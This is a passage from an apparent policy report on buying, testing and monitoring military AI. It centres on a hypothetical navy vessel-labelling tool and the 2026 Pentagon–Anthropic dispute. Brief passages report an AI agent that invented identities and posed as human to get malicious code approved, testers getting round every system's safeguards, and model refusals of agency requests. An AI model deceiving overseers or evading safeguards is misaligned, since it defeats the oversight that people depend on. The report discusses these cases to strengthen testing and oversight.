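The contract should require the supplier to deliver the exact version that ships will use at least 30 days before the navy must decide on it, so that the navy can run it on its own computers. It should let testers attack the model and share the results with any part of government, and require the supplier to hand over its own original results, including failures. A supplier that stayed silent about open hazards, as BAE did with the Nimrod, would then be in breach of contract.

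According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Defense Department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to questions and requests but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation.

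Rights to data and models are harder to negotiate. GAO explains that the US government's rights can depend on how a company developed a product and who paid for it. If the navy funds the vessel tool, it can reasonably ask for three things:

- The navy owns the images its ships record, and the supplier needs written permission to train other products on them.
- The navy receives the training data it paid for, in a form that another company could use.
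- The navy may keep running any version it has accepted until the contract ends, even if the supplier stops selling that version.

Without the first two, a navy that falls out with its supplier may have to start collecting images from scratch. The supplier of a general-purpose language model will probably refuse to hand over its training data, but the navy should still insist on the third. Otherwise the supplier can force the navy to choose between an untested version and no tool at all.

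### Notice of updates and incidents

The White House told agencies in June 2026 to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a good rule, but only testing can show which changes are material, so the supplier should have to report every change.

For the vessel tool, the supplier might give 30 days' notice, describe what it retrained and why, and send the new version to Farrow. The new version would never install automatically, and the old one would stay available until she had finished testing. An urgent security fix could go through on one day's notice with a shorter test. The clause prevents a ship from sailing with a model nobody approved and gives the navy the record of changes it needs for an AI version of SUBSAFE's re-entry control.

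The supplier will also hear about faults from its other customers. A port authority using the same tool, for example, might find that it misses unlit boats in heavy rain. The contract should require the supplier to tell the navy about any dangerous fault within 72 hours, whoever found it. In return, the navy should give the supplier enough detail about its own incidents to reproduce them, which may require staff with security clearances on both sides. The contract should penalise the supplier for hiding faults but not for reporting them promptly, because it will send fewer reports if they cost it money. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by the Defense Department's large AI suppliers, which could set a common minimum.

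### Acceptance and exit

If the navy pays in full on delivery, it loses most of its power to get faults fixed, and officials who have spent the money will want to use the tool. The contract could hold back 40% of the price until the tool passes Farrow's trials, run with ordinary crews and on images the supplier has never seen. Both sides should agree in advance on the number of trials and permitted failures. Every later version should have to pass too. GAO found that some agencies now buy AI as a continuing service, so a single acceptance test at the start covers less and less of what they use.

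The tests should count refusals as well as errors. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A refusal that is a nuisance in an office might be dangerous on a ship's bridge, so the navy should find it in a trial.

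The exit clause needs the most planning, because a service that can't leave a supplier will keep using an unsafe tool. The Department of War strategy memorandum of January 2026 requires programme managers to obtain interfaces and documents good enough for another company to connect its own product "without prime contractor support". A good clause would also require the supplier to return the navy's data in a standard format and support the tool at the existing price for up to a year while the navy moves to a replacement. These duties should apply whichever side ends the contract.

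A year may sound generous, but replacing the vessel tool takes a while even if everything goes well:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choose a new supplier | 60 days |
| Test the new tool for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 75 days |
| Install it on 60 ships, with three teams taking two days per ship | 40 days |
| Total | 175 days |

In March 2026 the US Defense Department gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The navy would finish five days before the deadline if every ship was in port when its team arrived.

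### What current rules leave out

Lugo and Davis tested how well US rules help a programme team write such terms. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software, which replaces one large delivery with repeated small ones. They invented two programmes, one for an AI system and one for ordinary software, and followed both through the planning documents and reviews that the pathway requires. At each point they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for the team's decisions.

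The rules consistently supported delivery in modules and general cybersecurity. They gave weaker guidance, or none, on governing training data, tracing a model back to its sources, deciding when to retrain it and handling drift. Extra guidance on AI filled some of these gaps, but teams have to know it exists. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a team may need, from the pathway's instruction to separate AI toolkits and service regulations. They conclude that teams resort to interpreting the rules locally and inconsistently, and recommend a special route for AI within the pathway and changes to the standard planning documents.

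The study shows what the rules contained in November 2025, but not how teams worked with them in practice. An experienced contracting officer might write a good retraining clause without any guidance. Still, the gaps are where AI differs most from other software, and they would be easy to fill. A model contract with a page on training data and a page on retraining would help a busy team more than adding another document to the existing twenty.

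Many procurement rules still assume that the supplier delivers a finished product. Goussac and Boulanin point out that military procurement systems usually suit complex hardware, such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. According to Lugo and Davis, CSIS argues that procurement designed for static software also suits AI poorly, because AI needs continual retraining. A contract that ends at delivery neither funds that retraining nor obliges the supplier to help with it.

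GAO found that four agencies were not set up to learn from one another's AI contracts. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and none of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said their policies didn't require it. Each new team may therefore have to work out its own terms on data rights and testing, and may repeat an earlier team's mistake. All four agencies, including the Defense Department, accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common bad terms are.

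Goussac and Boulanin's study for SIPRI compares reforms in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. They find that states are trying to buy AI faster by working more closely with suppliers, buying in small, repeated steps, and trying new methods of assurance. Each of these changes could also improve safety. Buying in small steps, for example, gives a service more chances to ask who is responsible for a system and whether it still needs it. But even after interviewing procurement officials, Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states carry out their promises on responsible AI within these faster processes. Their case for procurement as a safety tool therefore rests mostly on what contracts could do.

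### New models within 30 days

In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to agree a schedule with AI suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The only other primary criterion is a benchmark for "model objectivity", meaning whether a model gives truthful answers without ideological tuning. Reliability at a military task is not a primary criterion, although a buyer could add it.

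There is a decent case for the rule, since new models are often better and crews using a year-old version may suffer errors that the supplier has already fixed. But the rule shifts risk from the supplier to the people who use the model. If installing it on a secure network takes ten days and preparing users takes five, testers have 15 of the 30 days left. At 40 trials a day, they can run 600 trials, which, if none fails, rule out failure rates above about 1 in 200. Crews find the rarer faults in use, and the official who accepts the residual risk has to sign without knowing much about them. A supplier that delays a military version for extra checks may lose the next contract to one that doesn't.

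The contract can relieve most of the time pressure by letting testing start earlier. If the supplier gives testers the model 60 days before public release, they have 75 days in total and can test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 while still meeting Hegseth's deadline. Suppliers may dislike this, since they often change a model until shortly before release and want to keep it secret. Early access is possible, though. In 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model, and it later gave government partners access.

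The schedule has to *enable* deployment within 30 days, so a service could require suppliers to deliver that fast and still let its testers and commanders decide when to use the model.

### "Any lawful use"

AI companies normally sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. The memorandum directed the department to buy models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026.

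Under the old terms, a supplier shared the job of spotting unsuitable uses. Anthropic's policy, for instance, covers uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The new terms give the whole job to the department. This is defensible because the department has the legal authority and can see what its people do with the model on classified networks, which the supplier often can't. But the department also needs to know where the model fails, and the supplier now has less reason to tell it.

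A captain may lawfully use a chatbot to identify ships at night even if nobody has tested it at night. If the department removes a supplier's limits, it should set its own, based on the conditions in which it has tested the system, and name an official who accepts the risk of using it outside those conditions.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

The new terms led to an open conflict in 2026. This timeline draws on the district court's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* and, for the latest filing, Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*:

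| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The department starts using a government version of Claude. The terms forbid mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Autumn 2025 | The department demands "all lawful uses". Anthropic agrees to drop most of its limits but keeps those two |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
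| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids defence contractors any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal court in California temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
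| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

The department argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier must not hold a veto. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander's objection is easy to understand. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no sign that Anthropic had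 tried to stop it. Thayer (2026) made the general point well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

Anthropic argued that its two limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail. It did not think Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

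Much of the technical argument concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Michael first told the California court that the company was reasonably likely to alter the model or even shut it off. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see the department's prompts, and that it can't change or switch off a model once it is on the department's systems. The government did not rebut this, but then argued that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted update. The department's own tests of each new model are the obvious safeguard, though they could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

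Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the designation, saying they were "very close". Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

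The Washington court applied a broader law, which covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that using training to build restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A supplier's good intentions don't matter in this reading. The majority said the question turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted Lin's view that Anthropic had no bad motive, but unlike her, they thought the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish speech.

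Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor a supply chain risk for openly enforcing limits the government dislikes, even in good faith. The National Law Review adds that ordinary features, such as the ability to send software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might also count as supply chain risks. This would be bad for safety, because a supplier that fears a ban may say less about what its model does badly, which a navy needs to know.

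The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work for now. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". By then, the full Washington court had not said whether it would rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. The rest of the government may still buy from Anthropic. Vetted US public-sector cybersecurity teams could use the company's Mythos 5.2 model by 1 December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) ("Anthropic's Claude enters the US government cloud and promptly finds 129,000 vulnerabilities").

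### Whether limits belong in contracts, statutes or command policy

Even if Anthropic was right about the risks and the department was right that a company shouldn't set military policy, somebody still has to decide what the armed forces may do with a model and write that decision down.

A contractual limit is quick to write, and the supplier knows the product better than anyone. But a contract binds only one supplier, so a buyer can escape the limit by switching to another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The limit is also hard to enforce. Anthropic's was purely a promise by the customer, and the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. Even when a company's executives are right, it is fair to object that voters did not choose them.

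Command policy, such as the US directive on autonomous weapons, applies to every model, whoever makes it. Commanders can adapt it to a particular harbour or enemy, and change it within days if it proves unworkable. That flexibility is also a weakness, because leaders who want to move faster can rewrite the policy, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive most of it.

A statute binds the department's leaders too. Legislators debate it in public, and the department can't waive it alone. But a statute is slow to pass and to correct, and a definition of "autonomous" that made sense one year might cover the wrong systems the next.

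The reason for a limit is probably the best guide to where to set it. If the public doesn't want its armed forces to do something, however well the technology works, the limit belongs in a statute. Mass surveillance of citizens is a clear example, and Congress should address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date. If the right answer depends on the place and the enemy, the limit fits better in command policy. If the concern is that a product doesn't work well enough, the contract should record what the supplier has tested and found, and the service should decide what to do about it.

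This division leaves a gap because Congress may take years to act, or never act, and until then a supplier's refusal may be the only limit. A company that believes a use is dangerous can still decline to sell, and even Thayer, who supports the department, accepts that. The department can then buy elsewhere without treating the refusal as sabotage.

When a product may be unreliable, the navy could keep "any lawful use" in the contract and still learn what the supplier knows about its reliability. The contract for the vessel tool might state that the supplier has tested it for labelling small boats in daylight and at night, but not for choosing targets without a person's approval. The navy could lawfully use the tool for either, but before the untested use, Rear Admiral Hollis would have to read the supplier's warning, ask Farrow what evidence she had, and sign to accept the risk.

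## Working with industry and academic researchers

Somebody has to judge whether the supplier's warning is complete before Rear Admiral Hollis signs for an untested use of the vessel tool. Ms Farrow's engineers know ships and sea trials, but few will have trained a large AI model or spent months trying to break one. Most people with that experience work for AI companies, universities or civilian government institutes. In 2019, Lewis urged the US Navy to work with industry and academia on AI's general weaknesses.

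Outsiders also see new kinds of failure first. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian body that tests advanced models, disclosed that two leading models had taken deceptive actions nobody had asked for during routine cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that, in the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code it had written. A navy testing an agent that plans searches would probably not think to look for this behaviour, but it can add a check once it knows about it.

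### Six ways to bring outsiders in

| Form | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Develops new test methods over several years | The model may be obsolete before the results arrive |
| Federally funded research centre | Keeps cleared staff who know the service and can see secret data | It depends on government sponsors for much of its income |
| Advisory panel | Questions policy and points out neglected risks | It meets rarely and sees what officials show it |
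| Hostile testing by outsiders | Finds many different failures quickly | It doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use |
| Seconded staff | Answer daily questions and teach colleagues | They may favour the employer they will return to |
| Government AI institute | Tests models before release, sometimes without their safeguards | It knows little about the service's missions |

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, and a civilian research council jointly fund doctoral training and university research on AI for intelligence analysis, according to Pathfinder International's *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence* (2026). A doctorate takes about four years, and a supplier with monthly releases would send 48 versions in that time. A service should therefore fund methods that work on any model, such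 as a better way to measure how a tool performs in fog.

In the US, a federally funded research centre is run by an outside organisation, usually a non-profit, and does long-term research for a government sponsor. CNA, where Lewis works, runs one. The Navy paid for his plan, which criticised the Defense Department's lack of action on safety, and CNA published it with a note that it did not necessarily represent the sponsor's opinion. That is a good sign of independence, although a centre that depends on government contracts may still choose its criticisms carefully.

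Governments can second staff to each other as well as borrow them from companies. A May 2026 agreement between the British and Australian AI institutes allows for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An engineer on loan from a supplier is often more useful than an official from another government, because she knows how the product was built, but she should not help choose between her employer and its rivals.

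### The military medicine pilot

The best-documented American example of crowdsourced adversarial testing comes from military medicine. The CDAO hired Humane Intelligence, which specialises in evaluating algorithms, to run the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the department's health records systems. Dark Reading published the CDAO's announcement of the results as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025).

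More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They tried to make three popular language models fail at two possible jobs, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging later products. (It had run an earlier exercise in spring 2024 that paid a bounty.)

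Eight hundred findings show that people who know medicine could get questionable answers from these models in many ways, which is a good reason not to field either use without more work. But the announcement calls the findings "potential" and does not break them down by model, use or severity. A slightly rude reply might count as one finding, the same as a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. Twenty participants could also have reported the same fault.

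The count can't give a failure rate either, because the announcement omits the number of attempts. If each of 200 participants tried 20 prompts, one attempt in five produced a finding; if each tried 200, one in 50 did. Both figures would overstate the rate in a clinic, where doctors aren't trying to cause errors, and might still miss errors that ordinary users don't notice.

A service could learn more from the same effort by splitting its crowd of testers into two groups that don't talk to each other. Experts then confirm the findings and merge duplicates. If the first group finds A distinct faults, the second finds B, and C faults are common to both, a rough estimate of the total is A × B ÷ C. For example, if the groups find 60 and 50 faults, with 30 in common, they have found 80 between them out of an estimated 100, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, since both groups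 tend to find the easy faults, but the service would still learn more from this estimate than from the count of 80 alone.

### Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) takes outside advice on policy from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel and publishes the panel's minutes. The second permanent secretary chairs the panel. Its outside members in 2024 included professors of ethics, computer science and military ethics, the head of an analytics company and an engineer from BAE Systems. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the treaty rule on legal reviews, was also a member. Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer at the CDAO, served in a personal capacity.

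MOD (2024) records that in May the panel discussed how the Army and the submarine agency were applying the directive on AI. The ministry had already issued the directive internally, so officials asked for advice on putting it into practice rather than comments on the text. The panel also considered urgent purchases for operations, which might leave little time to test the AI. Giving up robustness and reliability for speed was described in the discussion as "questionable". Four outside members, including Moyes, could not attend.

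In September the panel reviewed a toolkit for rating ethical risks and a set of training cards for AI developers, according to MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*. Members asked who would keep a project's risk log up to date and where the ministry would find experts to help with assessments. The following year, the RAISOs reported a shortage of such experts.

The panel can't block anything. The May minutes call it a "sounding board", and neither set of minutes records a vote. Its influence depends mostly on the chair, who also decides on AI projects with severe or critical ethical risk and so can act on its advice. But the panel can't examine a system in any depth in a two-hour meeting. The ministry could make the advice harder to ignore by publishing a reply to each recommendation within, say, 60 days, and by letting members pick one project a year to examine closely.

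Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because few people know the subject. A panel member, David Whetham of King's College London, led the team that won a competitive contract to develop the training cards. Nothing in the minutes suggests that he did anything improper. Since members may also be suppliers, the ministry should at least collect details of their conflicts of interest with a view to publishing them, as it said in May it would.

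### Government institutes that test frontier models

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it can do. The agreements also cover testing in classified environments.

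The Defense Department takes part through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that the institute set up in November 2024. The CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA) were among the first members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects, alongside cyber, nuclear and biological risks, and says more than ten agencies now participate. No public account seems to explain what defence staff have done with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether any finding has changed a military system.

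President Trump expanded the NSA's role with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the scheme should cover only models with a marked jump in cyber capability.

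A cyber test won't show whether a model can plan a search at sea. But early access could help the navy if its own testers were included, because 30 extra days would triple the time they have for trials under Hegseth's 30-day target.

Britain's institute, AISI, is larger than CAISI. In May it had roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government backing. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The British sum probably covers several years, so the gap in annual funding is smaller than it looks. Computer Weekly reported in February 2025 that AISI would work with Dstl on the risks of frontier AI.

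By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested, although the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is real progress against casual users, but an enemy intelligence service can spare several hours, so a navy should not count a supplier's safeguards as protection against one.

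Neither institute can keep a model out of military use. AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and the American order rules out compulsory clearance.

AISI can also lose access, because the companies are foreign and the agreements are voluntary. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list every model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him warning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A defence ministry should therefore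 write test access into its own contracts, even if a friendly institute already has it.

### The British market for AI assurance

A ministry can also pay a company to assess AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines the market for this service. The study, carried out for the Alan Turing Institute with support from Imperial College London, draws on a review of public guidance and 15 interviews with officials and industry providers held between August and October 2025.

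One study found large differences in how much organisations rely on outside assessors. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few outside assessors existed, and still do most of the work themselves. The police sent their facial recognition system to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Defence uses a mixture of internal and outside assessment. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in its general safety and performance testing but called its AI assurance "nascent", and several said outside help was critical because the ministry lacked skills and staff.

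The study compares the main options. In-house work builds knowledge of the systems and suits the organisation's needs, but takes a lot of money and people to set up. Outside assessors are available at once and bring varied methods, but the ministry's staff learn less. A shared public laboratory could serve several departments quickly until demand exceeded its capacity. One interviewee favoured a mixture in which the government sets the criteria, contractors produce evidence that they have met them, and the government checks it. This seems the best fit for a service with few experts, as long as they keep enough skill to check the evidence.

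A buyer currently has no good way to tell which assessors are competent, because nobody certifies them. Karner and colleagues recommend certification, clearer requirements and trying outside assessors on low-risk systems first. The navy could run its own trial by giving three firms an old version of the vessel tool with ten faults that Farrow already knows about. A firm that finds eight of them is a better choice than one that finds three, even if the second firm writes a longer report.

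Fifteen interviews can show what buyers and sellers complain about, but not whether outside assessment makes systems safer. Some interviewees sell these assessments, and the study's purpose was to help the market for them grow. Using an assessor from outside the ministry does not by itself guarantee a careful assessment. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it, and it now runs testing and evaluation at 16 ministry sites.

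### Secrecy, clearances and publication

Assessors often can't see the training data or learn how the service will use a system, so they test for the wrong things. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that work with secret data may require security-cleared staff or "List X" contractors (firms approved to hold classified material), which leaves few to choose from. The same few firms then win the next contract because they already have clearances.

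The service can divide the work so that fewer people need a security clearance. University researchers could attack the vessel tool with public photographs of fishing boats, and only Farrow's cleared staff would test it against the navy's list of known vessels. MYSTIC DEPOT, the US Defense Department's planned test software, could support this division. The project calls for ways to build benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, according to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. For academic work that does require clearance, the service can clear a small pool of researchers before it needs them.

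Academics need to publish because their careers depend on it and because other researchers can then find their mistakes. A navy can fairly object to a paper that would reveal to an enemy which disguise fools its cameras. A workable contract might give the navy 45 days to ask the author to remove specific details, with silence counting as consent. If the paper describes a fault that the supplier can fix, the author could delay publication until the fault is fixed or an agreed date arrives, whichever comes first.

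The American scheme for frontier models leans much further towards secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from learning what the government can detect. But she objects that researchers cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Such a summary would answer much of her objection at little risk.

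### Suppliers who assess their own products

Officials complained to Karner and colleagues that AI suppliers "mark their own homework". A supplier knows its product best, and its tests are often the only ones available when a service has to choose. The danger is that the supplier decides which failures to look for and which to report.

Two American measures address this in part. Six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that commits them to audits and third-party evaluations, but it is voluntary and the president described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would go further for companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the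 department about their security practices and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. Congress has not passed the bill, and the information would still come from the companies.

A military service can check a supplier's results cheaply by repeating a random sample of them. If a tenth of the results are wrong, repeating ten gives a 65% chance of catching at least one error, and repeating 30 gives a 96% chance. The service should pick the sample after the supplier has handed over all its results. It should also hire and pay any outside assessor itself, since a firm that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient.

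### Dependence on a few firms

Only a few companies build frontier models, and they also employ many of the people who understand how these models fail. A service may therefore buy both the product and the expert advice about it from the same firm.

The US has tried to widen its choice of AI suppliers. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. But the eight agreements provide fewer than eight alternative suppliers of AI models, because some of the companies mainly supply chips or computing capacity.

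MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI told agencies to make it easier to bring in models from several suppliers and to plan a test range, subject to funding. A government test range would reduce dependence on suppliers' own evidence. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. That could further narrow the department's choice of suppliers, which its dispute with Anthropic has already reduced.

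### Google, Project Maven and researchers who refuse

Some experts don't want to work for the military at all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies took over, and the project grew into the targeting system that US forces used in Iran. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and was one of eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

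When a company returns to military work, some researchers may still refuse to take part. When AISI announced its work with Dstl, the research institute AI Now warned that frontier models carry significant risks for national security, partly because of their cyber vulnerabilities. People who hold that view may reasonably fear that their help would make an unsafe system look respectable. But they also have a good reason to take part. The Defense Department went ahead with Maven without Google, and a system built without its sharpest critics may have more faults.

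A service can attract more researchers by saying exactly what the work is for and keeping to that purpose. Suppose the navy wants a university to study why vision models miss unlit boats at night. A civilian research council could fund the project and let the researchers publish, because the same fault might cause a ferry to hit a fishing boat. Researchers should be able to leave if the navy later wants to use their work for choosing targets. Some will still refuse to take part, but the navy should read their published criticism.

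## Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal from use

Testers and outside experts will miss some of the vessel tool's faults, and crews on 60 ships will find them. A crew that notices a fault and switches the tool off protects only its own ship, so the navy needs a way to turn what crews see into a correction for everyone. It should have six things in place before the tool goes to sea:

- **Logs.** For each vessel, the tool stores the image, time, position, model version, its label and what the crew did next.
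- **Checks for drift.** Staff regularly compare a random sample of labels with what the vessels turned out to be. They also watch for warning signs that need no correct answer, such as a rise in "unknown" labels.
- **Limits.** Rear Admiral Hollis, who accepted the risk, decides in advance which error rate or change in conditions triggers a new review.
- **Reports.** Any sailor can report an error, including one that the crew caught in time.
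- **Investigation.** Someone outside the programme finds out why the error happened.
- **A named person who can suspend the tool.** In the navy's table of duties this is Commodore Greaves. (Britain's AI directive requires a halt in severe cases but names nobody to order it.)

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* lets a team call a system assured only while somebody keeps retesting it, at set intervals or after particular events. It also counts a worn sensor as a form of drift. Salt on a camera lens can make the vessel tool less accurate even though the model hasn't changed.

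### From a sailor's report to a corrected model

Suppose a sailor on night watch sees a boat turn sharply and accelerate towards the ship. The tool has labelled it a fishing boat, but it is a patrol boat. It turns away and nobody is hurt. The report might then go through these steps:

1. **That night,** the sailor presses a button that saves the last ten minutes of footage and adds two lines of explanation. Commander Price, the captain, tells the watch to ignore the tool's labels until daylight.
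2. **Day 1:** The ship's responsible AI officer sends the report to Ms Farrow's test office.
3. **Day 2:** Farrow's staff run the footage through their own copy of the same version and get the same wrong label, which rules out a fault in the ship's computer. They search other ships' logs and find six similar errors, all at night and near one port.
4. **Day 3:** Greaves restricts the tool across the fleet. It still labels small boats by day but shows "unknown" at night.
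5. **Day 10:** Lieutenant Commander Voss's analysts find the cause. The enemy has fitted its patrol boats with the bright lamps that squid fishermen use.
6. **Day 40:** The supplier delivers a version retrained on new night images. Farrow has kept some of those images back for testing.
7. **Day 50:** The new version passes on the images she kept back and does no worse than the old one elsewhere. Mr Penrose approves it, and Greaves lifts the restriction as each ship installs it.
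8. **Day 51:** The navy tells the sailor what it found and changed. Farrow's staff start checking a fresh sample from the ships.

It is easy to forget to reply to the sailor who made the report, but people stop reporting if they never hear back. The restriction on day 3 matters most for safety because it protects the other ships seven weeks before the new model arrives.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when developers do not hear from operators until final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. In one of its examples, Israeli users reported a timing fault in the Patriot air-defence system in February 1991. Two weeks later, the fault stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The corrected software reached the battery's base the next day.

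### Nine errors in 200 cases

Reports can't show how often the tool is wrong, because crews miss some errors and don't report others. To estimate the error rate, the navy needs people to check a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's label. Suppose the tool mislabelled 2% of small vessels in testing. After the tool has been at sea for some months, staff check 200 cases and find nine errors, or 4.5%.

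If the true rate is still 2%, the navy should expect four errors. The chance of nine or more is

1 − Σ (from k = 0 to 8) C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200−k) ≈ 0.020

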